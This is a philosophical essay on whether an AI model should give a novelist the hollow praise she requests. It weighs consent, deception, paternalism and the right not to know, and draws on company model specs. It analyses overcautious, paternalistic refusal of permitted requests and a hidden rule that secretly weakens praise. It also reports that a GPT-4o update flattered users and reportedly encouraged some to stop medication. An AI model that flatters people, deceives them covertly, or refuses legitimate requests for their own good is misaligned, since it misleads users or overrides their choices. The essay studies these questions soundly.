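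The weak result for objective measurements matters less for the novelist than for a patient with a damaged knee, because comfort is a feeling and we mostly learn about feelings by asking. But everyone in these trials knew whether they had received a placebo, so some may have reported feeling better because they thought they should. One later result is hard to explain that way. *Open-label placebos reduce hair cortisol concentrations and psychological distress* (Liedtke, Schaefer and Enge, 2026) describes a four-week trial with 134 students who had oral exams coming up, in which the placebo lowered both the distress they reported and the level of cortisol, a stress hormone, in their hair.

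Researchers usually give placebo patients a reason to expect some benefit. In the standard explanation, patients hear that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body responds automatically, that they don't need a positive attitude, and that they should take the pills faithfully. Fendel and colleagues found no clear benefit without such encouragement, although eight comparisons were too few to establish that the encouragement made the difference. The 2026 editorial *Optimizing the therapeutic potential in clinical settings* describes a trial with fibromyalgia patients in which pain decreased over time in those who received positive instructions about their placebo and increased in those who received neutral ones. Nobody has given the novelist a reason to think that hollow praise will help, so she may benefit less from it than these patients did from their pills.

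Unlike praise, a pill isn't a statement, and everything the doctor says about it can be true. The trials therefore show that people can benefit without being deceived, but not that saying something false by agreement is honest. The assistant could come closer to what the doctor does by writing, "I'd say this about any chapter, but hearing it may cheer you up anyway," and then praising her.

Even the doctor can mislead patients by calling the placebo effect "powerful", which is hard to reconcile with an average effect of 0.35 and no clear change in objective measurements. Similarly, an assistant that oversold the benefits of hollow praise would be deceiving the novelist about how much the praise could help her, even if it never misled her about the quality of her chapter.

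### When agreement counts

The idea that consent makes a falsehood innocent is old. The seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius held that lying violates a person's right to judge for himself, and that nobody can lie to someone who has expressly agreed to hear untruths. He thought presumed consent could be enough, so that a man who comforts a sick friend with a false belief does not wrong him. Critics find this sort of definition too lax. The sick friend, for example, has agreed to nothing and doesn't know that anything is being kept from him.

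The novelist has agreed to the pretense, but her agreement counts only if she knows what it covers. Her request, "Tell me it's wonderful," allows pretense about this chapter for this evening, but not in advice about literary agents or feedback on next week's chapter.

The user must also be able to stop the pretense and get a straight answer, just as a theatergoer can leave or a child can say he isn't playing anymore.

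Nobody should have manipulated the user into agreeing to the pretense, either. Suppose the assistant harshly criticizes her chapter and then asks, "Would you rather I just said nice things?" A friend might ask this innocently, but if the company had designed the sequence to keep people talking, her yes would be weak evidence of what she wanted. The same is true if months of unrequested praise created the craving she now asks the assistant to satisfy.

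Now suppose she types, "Keep praising me even if I later ask for the truth." Two weeks later she writes, "Honestly, is it any good?" If she has forgotten her instruction, another "it's wonderful" deceives her. If she remembers it, the reply doesn't deceive her, but she can no longer end the pretense and get an honest answer from the assistant. In either case, the assistant shouldn't follow the earlier instruction. Her question could still be part of the pretense, so she could choose in advance a phrase that always ends it. If she hasn't, the assistant can ask whether she wants an honest answer.

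Forgetting the agreement causes trouble even when the user doesn't ask for the truth. The user who told an assistant in March to be encouraging, but has forgotten by August and takes its praise at face value, did consent, and some consent survives forgetting. If you tell your friends you would love a surprise party and then forget, they don't wrong you by throwing one, because you agreed not to know about it beforehand. But the user agreed to hear praise she knew was hollow, and by August she no longer knows that it is. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count intentionally letting someone acquire or keep a false belief as deception, even if the deceiver does nothing to cause it. On that view, an assistant that still had the March instruction, and could tell that the user had forgotten it, would be deceiving her by keeping quiet, if it can form intentions. A brief reminder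 would prevent this.

A user who remembers that the praise is pretense can also start to believe it. After six months, the novelist might write, "I know you say this every night, but I think this one really is wonderful, so I'm sending it to agents tomorrow." She may simply have written a better chapter. But if her confidence comes from the compliments, the pretense is no longer shared, because she now treats them as information about her work. The assistant should then stop pretending, as an actor should stop if someone in the audience calls the police about a staged murder. Until she gives some sign like this, the assistant risks distorting her judgment but isn't deceiving her.

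### Effects she doesn't notice

A critic may reply that there won't always be a sign. In the department-store experiments, flattery that readers had seen through still left them with a favorable automatic reaction. The novelist's request can settle how both parties understand the words, the critic says, but it can't stop the words from affecting her without her awareness. If they do, she never agreed to that effect and can't notice it and object.

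Even if hollow praise raises the novelist's opinion of her chapter, it might not strictly be deception. On one definition that the encyclopedia discusses, deceiving people means giving them misleading evidence, so someone who made you believe in vampires by operating on your brain would not have deceived you. If the praise works by a kind of reflex, it is more like the operation than like a lie. But that does little to defend it, since few people would rather have the operation than be lied to.

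A better reply is that people can consent to effects they won't notice, as long as they know about them beforehand. A patient can consent to a sedative without being able to feel it acting on the brain. Patients given open-label placebos hear that the body responds automatically, and they take the pill partly for that reason. The novelist could be told that requested praise may lift her mood whether or not she believes it, and that several days later she may think a little better of the chapter because of it. If she still wants the praise, she has consented to those effects too.

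This works better for her mood than for her judgment. She asked for a warm feeling, which arrives automatically, but the praise also has the side effect of raising her opinion of the chapter, and that makes her worse at telling whether the arrangement still suits her. She can partly protect herself by writing down what she thinks of the chapter before she asks for the praise, then rereading her note before she decides anything. But she has a reason to do this only if she knows about the side effect, and she wouldn't learn about it from "it's wonderful, no notes tonight."

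## Whether refusing the praise is paternalistic

If the novelist knows that the compliment is hollow and how it may affect her judgment, the assistant doesn't deceive her by giving it. The assistant might still refuse because it, or the company that built it, thinks the praise is bad for her. Paternalism is overriding or replacing a person's own choice for that person's good, and people tend to resent it even when the paternalist is right. But the assistant would only be declining to write a sentence, not forcing the novelist to do anything, so whether its refusal is paternalistic depends on how we define the term.

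### Interfering with a choice and replacing a judgment

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin suggests that someone acts paternalistically toward another person if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy without her consent, and only because he believes it will be good for her. This can be true even if she doesn't object, because she may not know what he is doing. Clear cases of interference include threatening her, lying to her, and withholding information she has a right to.

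Dworkin finds the condition about interference the hardest to apply. He imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money and so leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with anyone's liberty.

Seana Shiffrin's alternative definition of paternalism, which Groll (2018) quotes in *Paternalism and Rights*, doesn't require interference. On her definition, a person acts paternalistically if she substitutes her own judgment or agency for someone else's, on a matter that concerns his interests or is legitimately his to control, because she thinks hers is in some respect better. Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* gives Shiffrin's example of refusing to help someone put up shelves because learning carpentry would be good for him and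 you don't trust him to learn without the push. Refusing because you are busy isn't paternalistic.

In *On Liberty*, the classic attack on paternalism, John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, never just for the adult's own good. "Over himself, over his own body and mind," he wrote, "the individual is sovereign." But he allowed people to reason with someone, persuade him or plead with him.

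In an example from Mill, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and someone who can't warn him in time may hold him back to find out whether he knows the danger. A soft paternalist, such as the philosopher Joel Feinberg, accepts this because the man may not be choosing voluntarily. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist has to let him, whereas a hard paternalist may sometimes stop him anyway. Feinberg was writing about the criminal law. Arneson (2005) points out in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg doesn't seem to take a position on private dealings, such as misinforming a friend about a health risk for her own good. Applying his distinction to a chatbot therefore goes beyond what he defended.

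### Four ways of not doing what she asked

The assistant could depart from the novelist's request in at least four ways, acting in each case only for her own good.

| Response | Does it interfere with her liberty or autonomy? | Does it replace her judgment? | Does it deceive her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It openly declines to praise the chapter | Probably not | Yes | No |
| It gives her the criticism she asked not to hear | Yes, with her choice of what to hear tonight | Yes | No |
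| It praises the chapter and slips in criticism | Yes, with the same choice | Yes | Only if it disguises the criticism |
| It quietly weakens the praise | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An open refusal leaves the user free to ask another assistant or write the compliment herself. Groll's closest example is Fatima, who is losing her hearing at loud concerts and ignores her doctors' advice to wear earplugs. She can only get to tonight's concert in her friend Rob's car, so he hides his keys to protect her hearing. Many people would call this paternalistic even though the keys are his. Groll thinks Rob wrongs Fatima, because competent adults have a right that others not act solely for their good without their authorization. This authorization is often implicit, as when someone gives them a present.

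If Groll is right, an assistant that refuses the novelist praise for her own good wrongs her a little, even though she had no claim to it. An example from Cholbi (2016), *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, helps show how small the wrong is. Someone who wants you to be more frugal might insist that you not buy her a birthday present, or might secretly disable the advertisements on your computer that tempt you to spend. Cholbi finds the first much less objectionable. Openly declining to praise the chapter is similar to turning down the present.

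The wording of a refusal can reveal the reason for it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how people lose control of their own judgment when using language models. Its examples of an assistant setting a boundary include "I'm not comfortable being the one to decide this for you" and "I don't think I should be your primary source for this." The first is about the assistant's role, while the second suggests that the user is relying on the wrong source. The novelist has more reason to find the second patronizing, since she isn't using the assistant as a source of anything.

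Giving her the criticism is more intrusive than declining, because she can't unread it. A list of faults would override the novelist's choice about what to hear tonight, unlike a warning label on a cigarette pack, which Dworkin says doesn't interfere with any smoker's liberty. According to Begon, the philosopher George Tsai argues that offering even good reasons can be paternalistic if the person hasn't yet had a chance to think the matter through. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that offering reasons can be objectionable, but says the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. This fits the novelist better, because she has already thought about the chapter and concluded that it's weak, but she said "no notes tonight."

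A close friend might be justified in refusing the praise. Duncan (2025), in *I Thought We Were Friends!*, notes that we often expect friends to tell us hard truths that we wouldn't accept from an acquaintance. She attributes this partly to the care and trust between friends, and to how much they let each other's opinions matter. A tutor may care about a pupil's self-esteem only as far as it affects his grades. Bengtson and Midtgaard deny that paternalism is less wrong between intimates. On either view, an assistant that isn't the novelist's friend can't use friendship to justify overriding her.

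Slipping criticism into the praise is in one way worse than stating it openly. If the reply began "Here are the problems," the novelist could stop reading. If it says "It's wonderful, and once you cut the ten slow pages in the middle it will be even better," she has read the criticism before she recognizes it. Dworkin discusses a similar worry about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option, such as placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. He suggests that a nudge limits someone's autonomy if she would reject its influence once she learned of it. The novelist rejected the criticism in advance, though she can at least see it on the screen and complain.

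The novelist has no chance to object if the assistant weakens the praise without telling her. Suppose she asks it to be as enthusiastic as it can, but a hidden rule lets it call a user's fiction "promising" and never "wonderful", so it tells her the chapter is promising. Dworkin describes a husband who secretly replaces sleeping pills with cough medicine to stop his wife from harming herself. He deceives her without asserting anything, and the assistant does the same by letting the novelist believe it is following her instructions.

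The weakened praise could also mislead her about the chapter. If she asks for the highest praise and gets "promising", she may take that as the assistant's real opinion and think less of her work. But the assistant would have used the same word for a masterpiece, because it was following a rule meant to protect her from empty praise.

### The argument for giving her the praise

Some researchers already treat requested praise as acceptable. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behavior in AI systems, instructs its grader not to count flattery as sycophancy if the user explicitly asked for it, for example by saying "be my hype person". The argument behind such an exemption might be this:

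1. The novelist is competent to decide what she hears about her own chapter.
2. She knows what she is asking for.
3. Her choice affects only herself.
4. When a competent, informed adult makes a choice that affects only herself, her choice should stand.
5. So the assistant should praise the chapter.

The first doubt about the novelist's competence is that she is miserable about her chapter. Feinberg's conditions for a fully voluntary choice, as Begon lists them, exclude coercion, ignorance, mistaken reasoning, hasty decisions and a disturbed emotional state, so perhaps her request isn't fully voluntary. But people mostly ask for comfort when they are upset, and if distress disqualified them, nobody could make a valid request for comfort when they needed it. Feinberg also treats voluntariness as a matter of degree, and a request for a kind sentence with nothing at stake surely needs less of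 it than a decision to resign.

Serious distress is different, because the request may be a sign of a problem that neither praise nor a refusal would address. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) discusses upset users who want the assistant to confirm that getting some external thing will solve their problem. Overriding them undermines their autonomy and loses their trust, but complying uncritically abandons the assistant's duty of care. The paper criticizes developers for largely neglecting the responses in between. The soft paternalist's treatment of the man on the bridge suggests one, which is to ask the novelist whether something has happened tonight and then respect her answer.

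Children are a clearer exception. In another of Groll's examples, Rob keeps his ten-year-old daughter, Fatima, home from a concert, and he does nothing wrong. Shiffrin wouldn't even call it paternalism, since he isn't treating an adult like a child. But Rob is entitled to decide because he is her father. An assistant that gets the novelist's message from a fourteen-year-old isn't her parent, and it may not know her age. Her request carries less authority than an adult's, and she may not fully understand that the praise is hollow. Those are reasons to explain what she is getting and to think harder about whether it's good for her, but they don't show that it's bad for her, as we saw with the father's lullaby.

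If the user has become dependent on the praise, a year of nightly requests may not show that she freely chooses it. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that a product designed to be addictive can gradually take over functions that used to belong to the user, even if the user is entirely satisfied. It concludes that "surface consent is therefore not evidence of autonomy," and recommends asking whether the person had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own, and whether she could disagree.

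These are good questions, but the conclusion is too strong. If a user's consent were no evidence, nothing she said could establish that she wanted the praise, and anyone who disapproved of her habit could dismiss her as dependent. Begon warns that the standard we set for competence may reflect our mistrust of certain groups, or of people who make choices we dislike. The novelist's two-hundredth request is weaker evidence of what she wants than her first, but it is still evidence. It would be stronger if she had recently gone two weeks without the praise and then chosen to go back to it.

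Another possible defense of refusing her is that it protects her future autonomy. Dworkin explains that this is essentially why Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery. But unlike a slave, the novelist can change her mind and stop asking on any night. The argument would have some force if the habit were making her unable to judge her own work, but we don't yet have evidence that requested praise does this.

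The second premise is true only if she knows that the praise may affect her judgment days later. Begon reports that the philosopher Jonathan Quong defines paternalism as involving a negative judgment about someone's ability to manage her own affairs, and lacking a piece of information through no fault of her own doesn't imply any such inability. So the assistant can tell her about the delayed effect without insulting her, as long as it doesn't also assess the chapter.

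The third premise holds, or very nearly holds, for the single evening. Groll notes the worry that hardly any actions concern only the person who performs them, and the novelist's partner may have to live with her mood. But if effects that small defeated the premise, people would have no private choices left. Resigning from her job is different if other people depend on her salary.

Hard paternalists reject the fourth premise, some on more ambitious grounds than others. In Dworkin's terms, a weak paternalist interferes only with means that are likely to defeat the person's own ends. She might refuse the praise because it will stop the novelist from revising, which the novelist wants to do. A strong paternalist thinks that people's ends can be mistaken too. Someone who refuses because she thinks enjoying such praise shows a lack of self-respect is a strong paternalist, and arguably a moral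 paternalist, since she aims to improve the novelist's character. That is an ambitious aim for a writing assistant, particularly when it is so doubtful that one evening's comfort shows any fault in the novelist.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Mill's principle protects people from compulsion, but doesn't entitle them to anyone's services. You have the right to decide what you eat, but a baker can still decline to make you a cake. The argument needs a further premise, that the assistant has no other good reason to refuse. It does establish that "it isn't good for you" is a poor reason to refuse if she is competent and informed and nobody else is affected.

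### Reasons that aren't about her good

A person might refuse to praise the novelist because he doesn't like to say things he doesn't believe, even as part of a game. We might think him stiff, but he is only deciding what he himself will say, not replacing her judgment about what is good for her with his own. That decision is his to make, just as it's up to you whether to spend your free time helping someone with shelves.

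It isn't clear that an assistant has standards of its own in this sense, but the company that makes it can have a similar reason to refuse. The company might want users to be able to trust every assessment the assistant gives, and decide that the safest way is never to let it give a hollow one. The rule is meant to benefit all users, including the novelist on the nights when she wants notes, so it needn't involve any distrust of her.

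A company's appeal to honesty can also be a pretext. We can test this by looking at what else its assistant will write. If the assistant will write wedding toasts, love letters from fictional admirers and a courtier's speech to a vain king, the company has no general objection to praise that isn't meant as true. If the assistant refuses only when the praise is for the user, the company probably thinks users can't handle it. Cholbi adds that people can act paternalistically without recognizing it, so even a sincere appeal to honesty doesn't rule out paternalism.

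The best reason to refuse the praise is that it can harm other people. Suppose a man has read his wife's private messages, and she is furious. He types, "I know you'll say anything I want. Tell me I was right." He may consent to being misled or flattered, but if the reply makes him less likely to apologize, it also harms his wife, who hasn't consented. This reason doesn't apply in the same way to the novelist, whose chapter doesn't involve a dispute with anyone.

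Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that approval could make him less willing to repair things with his wife. Knowing that the approval is automatic may weaken the effect, but she could reasonably object that the risk falls on her.

An assistant can refuse to take his side without telling him how to handle the quarrel. In their live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed the disapproving chatbot to stay polite and empathetic, and not to suggest any action, such as apologizing, unless the user asked about it. An assistant could do even less by declining to say who was right, while still acknowledging that he is having a horrible week. The exemption in *EUDAIMONIA* doesn't distinguish his request from the novelist's. It also covers users who say "always agree with me," which could include agreeing about somebody else's conduct.

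### Whether she may choose not to know

The novelist who asks for no notes is claiming a right to remain ignorant for the evening. Medical ethicists have debated similar claims for decades, mostly in cases where patients don't want to learn about a disease or a genetic risk. Davies (2020) sets out two main arguments for such a right in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*. The first is that bad news can be very distressing, especially if there is no effective treatment. The second is that an autonomous person should direct her own life, including what she learns about it.

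Opponents reply that the distress is often mild and soon passes. They also argue that if autonomy means making one's own decisions, it can't justify refusing the information that good decisions require. *From a Right to a Preference* (Dive, 2021) argues that not wanting to know is better understood as a preference, which doctors should weigh along with other considerations.

The reply about autonomy is weak in the case of the single evening, because the novelist isn't deciding anything. It is much stronger the night before she decides about her job, because what she is declining to hear may be directly relevant to her choice.

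Davies thinks a patient can have a moral obligation to learn something and still have a right not to hear it from her doctor. The obligation comes from the burden her ignorance would place on others. If she declines information about a treatable condition and gets sicker, a publicly funded health service may have to pay more for her care. But it isn't the doctor's job to enforce all her obligations, and the doctor may not know whether her reasons are good. The right applies to medical professionals, because of their institutional power, but not to everyone. Her father may still tell her the result of his own genetic test, even though it reveals something about her genes.

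By analogy, if the novelist's partner depends on her income, she may owe it to him to hear the criticism before she resigns, but it doesn't follow that the assistant may force it on her. The company behind the assistant she confides in is more like the hospital than like her father, so Davies's reason for restricting professionals applies to the company to some extent.

Davies allows doctors to remind patients, in general terms, of the risks of not knowing. The assistant could likewise say, "If you're deciding anything soon, ask me for a proper read first." Davies also points out that some advice makes sense only for people who have a particular disease, so giving it would tell the patient what she didn't want to know. If the assistant gave its reminder only to people whose chapters are bad, the reminder would likewise reveal its verdict. To avoid this, the assistant should base the reminder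 on whether the user seems to face a decision, not on how good the chapter is.

The analogy only partly supports the novelist. A doctor respects a patient's wish not to know by keeping quiet, and doesn't have to tell her that she is perfectly healthy. Similarly, a right not to hear the notes would protect the novelist from unwanted criticism, but it wouldn't entitle her to be told that the chapter is wonderful.

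### One rule for millions of conversations

A friend who declines to flatter the novelist makes a judgment about her, and she can ask someone else. A company that trains its assistant to refuse decides for every user without knowing any of them. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which is about designing AI to help people flourish, asks who has the standing to define flourishing, and mentions individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions. The novelist has the best claim to decide what is good for her on the single evening. A company may know more than she does about how praise affects people in general, but it doesn't know what the chapter means to her.

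A rule also has to work for people in very different situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask for hollow praise one night and 10,000 of them are about to make a serious decision. Refusing everyone would disappoint 990,000 people to protect the other 10,000. If the assistant instead tried to detect the decisions, catching 80 percent of them and raising a false alarm in 5 percent of the other conversations, it would flag 8,000 people correctly and 49,500 by mistake. About six in seven flags would be wrong, so the assistant should respond to a flag with something mild, such as asking whether a decision is coming up.

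One way to judge such a rule is to ask whether users would agree to it in advance. Dworkin describes a theory on which paternalism is justified if we would all accept it, given suitable knowledge and motivation. For example, we might accept having to wear seat belts because we know we are careless about the future. Many users would probably accept a brief question before a big decision, but it seems less likely that they would all agree never to hear a hollow compliment again. The company could also avoid guessing by letting each user choose.

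The company has to choose some default, because an assistant with no instructions must still respond to a chapter somehow, and that default will influence people who never change the settings. Cass Sunstein, who helped originate the idea of nudging, holds that such designs should be open to public scrutiny, at least when officials are responsible for them. The case for applying this to companies is strong, whatever the law requires them to disclose. If the company publishes its rule about praise, the novelist can see what it has decided for her and choose another product.

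People are more inclined to return to a chatbot that approves of them, so a company has a financial reason to accept the argument that giving the novelist the praise she requests every night respects her autonomy. That incentive doesn't make the argument wrong. A baker can profit from selling cake and still respect customers' choices. But the argument is weaker if the company's own unrequested praise created her craving.

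A company may also forbid hollow praise out of self-interest, for example because a newspaper has mocked its assistant for flattery or because its lawyers are worried. That isn't paternalism by Dworkin's definition, because the company isn't acting for the user's good, though she might prefer a refusal that was honestly paternalistic.

An outsider can check whether a company means what it says about autonomy by looking at how it handles requests that cost it money. The novelist might ask the assistant to stop offering compliments, to refuse them after her third request in a week, or to remind her to call her old classmate instead. A company that honors her wish for praise but makes these instructions hard to find, or lets them lapse after a few days, isn't deferring to her judgment.

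## What an assistant owes a user who prefers encouragement to candor

A company that wants to respect the novelist's choice still has to decide how its assistant should reply to her. The assistant could give her the praise she asks for, because she is an informed adult. It could be candid but gentle, never calling a weak chapter wonderful. Or it could give the praise only if she understands what she is getting and nothing important depends on the praise.

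### The model people complained about and then missed

The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* reports that the guidelines OpenAI published in February 2025 asked for a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise." Two months later, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that became its best-known failure to follow that rule, and began withdrawing it after three days. According to Winecoff's *Artificial Sweeteners* (2025), some users reported that the model had encouraged them to stop taking their medication or lash out at strangers. Altman admitted that it had become "too sycophant-y and annoying."

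In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users protested that the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that people complained the assistant was cold after earlier complaints that it was too affirming.

The protest is some evidence that people knowingly wanted the warmth. By August, anyone who followed the news could have learned that GPT-4o tended to flatter, and some of the users Altman described had explicitly asked for the "yes man". But the protesters were asking for the milder version that remained after the rollback, and many may have missed its writing style or just disliked a sudden change. Also, a user who knows that a model tends to flatter knows only as much as the man with the general warning. The episode shows that many people wanted a warmer assistant, but not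 how many of them, like the novelist, wanted praise they knew to be hollow. True encouragement might have satisfied the rest.

### The case for serving the request

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) makes a general argument for doing what users ask. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone. Someone who favors granting the novelist's request can make the same argument about her well-being. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists disagree about what her comfort is worth, and a company that refuses her for her own good has to take a side, whereas one that complies leaves the question to her.

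She is also well placed to correct a mistake, because she will probably notice if the praise makes her feel worse and needn't ask for it again. The company is unlikely ever to find out if a refusal deprives her of something good.

These arguments work well for the single evening, but they depend on her being informed. She may not know that praise she disbelieves could still sway a choice days later, or she may gradually start to believe it. Applied strictly, this position would have the assistant praise her the night before she decides about her job, even if she has told it about the decision, because she knows about the decision too. It seems better to tell her about the delayed effect first, but accepting that means putting a condition on the praise.

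### The case for kind candor

Anderson and colleagues observe that the people we trust with our long-term development are willing to say things we don't want to hear. A good therapist doesn't accept every story a client tells, and a good mentor doesn't praise every idea. This explains what is wrong with flattering the man who has only seen a warning. But a mentor who had been honest about the novelist's work for years might not lose her trust by saying, "It's wonderful, now go to bed," at the end of a bad day, if she had asked him to say it.

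A better argument against ever giving hollow praise is that an assistant can tell so little about the person typing. Someone who writes "Tell me it's wonderful" might be playing, or might hope to hear a sincere yes. A friend can usually hear the difference, but an assistant often sees the same few words in both cases. If it never gives hollow praise, it can't mistakenly give it to someone who wants a sincere answer.

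Other people may read the praise without knowing that the user asked for it. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant sincerely calls 5% of chapters wonderful and calls another 5% wonderful only because the writer told it to. Someone who sees only the compliment, such as the writer's partner looking at a screenshot, should then consider it equally likely to be sincere or hollow. An assistant can avoid this problem by staying candid or by clearly marking the praise as requested.

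A candid assistant can still respect a writer's request for "no notes tonight" by saying what is good about her chapter and saving its criticism for later. But it can't easily hide its overall opinion. If it calls good chapters wonderful when other writers ask it to, but declines to say so about hers, she will correctly infer that it doesn't think much of her chapter. To avoid giving her a verdict she asked not to hear, it would have to refuse all such requests, however good the chapter, and tell her so: "I don't say that on request about anyone's work."

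### The case for conditional praise

The main reason to attach conditions to praise is that the same compliment can be harmless on one occasion and harmful on another. Li and colleagues look for the boundary between social alignment (being polite, empathetic and supportive) and epistemic integrity (staying grounded in truth and evidence). They count excessive praise and validation as sycophancy only if it can misguide the user.

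They also grade sycophancy as low, medium or high in severity, depending on how far a reply departs from good judgment and what consequences it could have. The praise the novelist receives on the single evening probably isn't sycophantic, because it is unlikely to misguide her. If it might sway her decision about her job, the sycophancy could be quite severe. The year of nightly praise may start harmless and get worse if she comes to believe the compliments. The praise the man receives is sycophantic from the start, since he may reasonably take it as an opinion.

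For people who want more than comfort, Anderson and colleagues argue that companies should build a mode that aims at users' well-being over the long run, make it easy to get, and let people decide whether to turn it on. The companies would judge it by outcomes such as less regret and steady progress toward goals. The user would choose whether the assistant acted as a concierge who does the task, a collaborator who thinks it through with her, or a coach who challenges her. The assistant could disagree with her if it briefly gave its reasons, and she could overrule it.

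One of their examples resembles the year of nightly praise. A user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals, and the assistant keeps answering that the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is wrong, but weeks of them can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation. Training that scores one reply at a time can't detect this. Of the remedies they suggest, the one that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping emotional support separate from endorsement. Training a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out takes more, and comparing whole conversations by whether people later regretted them takes the most.

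When the assistant notices such a pattern, they want it to slow down, say what it has noticed and ask whether the user would like a different mode before it tries anything stronger. This approach is promising for the novelist after two hundred requests, because it gives her information and leaves the decision to her.

Their definition of well-being suits some other cases less well. They define it as how far a conversation supports someone's longer-term functioning, rather than their mood at the time. The dying painter who asks to hear that his watercolors are wonderful has no long-term future, so judging a mode only by later outcomes would give his comfort no value. They do say that users should be able to switch modes, which would help him if he didn't have to argue for it.

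The assistant can usually check the conditions for offering comfort without mentioning them, so they need not make the praise less comforting. If the novelist wrote the request herself and nothing in the conversation suggests that a decision is near, the assistant can just praise the chapter.

Conditional praise seems the best of the three positions. Her single evening of praise is harmless because she knows it is hollow, nothing depends on it, and she can stop whenever she likes. It makes sense for the assistant to respond when one of these facts changes, but it has to notice the change. If a company's assistant regularly mistakes hopeful people for playful ones, the company has good reason to prefer kind candor.

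### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that its models need to understand what people intend and value because instructions don't cover every situation.

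Faithfulness to intent favors giving the novelist her praise on the single evening, because she wants what she asked for. The case is harder the night before her decision. The Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally against one that privately decides what someone really wants. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help him reflect, but it should not act as if he had already changed his mind. By analogy, the assistant should mention the novelist's decision, then give her the praise if she still wants it.

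Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. That clearly rules out the man's unrequested compliment. Whether it rules out the novelist's is less clear, because she has told the assistant what she wants to hear. Constantin adds that most of the rules are defaults that users can change, and Mowshowitz writes that users can explicitly override any rule set at the user level. If users can override the rule against telling people what they want to hear, her message does so.

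The other two relevant values could support either answer. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That is a reason to respect her request tonight, but also to ask about it after two hundred nights. Care includes attending to people's circumstances and following social norms, some of which, like those for wedding toasts, call for hollow praise. The five values alone don't settle whether praise on request is a service or a lapse. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The novelist's case would have been a useful difficult one to include.

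An earlier revision, on August 18, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Suppose the novelist writes, "Since the chapter is wonderful, help me word my resignation." If the assistant drafts the letter without comment, it builds on a premise it supplied to comfort her. Li and colleagues call this premise endorsement, and it can mislead her even if the original compliment didn't.

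Anthropic's constitution describes the character and conduct the company wants its Claude models to have. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid even white lies, such as telling someone you love a gift you dislike. But these standards apply only to sincere assertions, not to performative ones, which both sides understand don't express the speaker's own view. Anthropic's examples of performative assertions include persuasive essays and role-play that the user has set up.

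The constitution's honesty standard doesn't forbid the novelist's compliment if both sides understand it as a performance. The man's compliment is a sincere assertion, so Claude shouldn't give it unless the chapter deserves it. "Just tell me it's good, please" is harder to judge because it might be an invitation to pretend or a plea for a white lie. The assistant has to know which one the user means before it can use the distinction between sincere and performative assertions.

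Anthropic also asks Claude not to flatter people or encourage a reliance on it that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. So a year of nightly praise could meet the constitution's honesty standard every night and still conflict with its guidance on the user's well-being. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The two approaches lead to similar behavior in the novelist's case, though OpenAI's defaults may give more weight to her instruction and Anthropic's to whether both sides understand the pretense.

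Either company's models may not behave as these documents describe. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and OpenAI released a model that doled out praise two months after saying it didn't want one that did.

### Choosing a tone

A company can avoid some of these judgments by letting users choose. The Verge Today reports that after the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI said "a single default can't capture every preference" among 500 million weekly users, and that people should be able to adjust ChatGPT's behavior as far as was safe and feasible. That August, it introduced preset personalities, and in November it renamed one "Friendly" and added another, "Candid". According to KIberblick, OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules in the October 2026 revision of the Spec so that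 style would depend more on each user's preferences.

Someone who chooses a friendly style may want bad news in a kind voice, and she has not agreed to hollow praise. If the company also makes the assistant's assessments more favorable in that style, she is in the same position as the man with the warning. A tone setting should therefore change how the assistant phrases its opinion, not the opinion itself. The company could test this by having the assistant grade the same chapters out of ten in every style and checking that the grades match.

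Hollow praise needs a separate setting, with a description such as "Praises your work regardless of its quality." Anderson and colleagues similarly want plain-language descriptions of what each mode changes, and want companies to disclose what each mode is optimized for. They concede that labels and defaults can still steer people, so somebody should audit those too. The setting would also have to expire or remind the user that it is on, because she could otherwise forget she had asked for encouragement and start to believe the praise.

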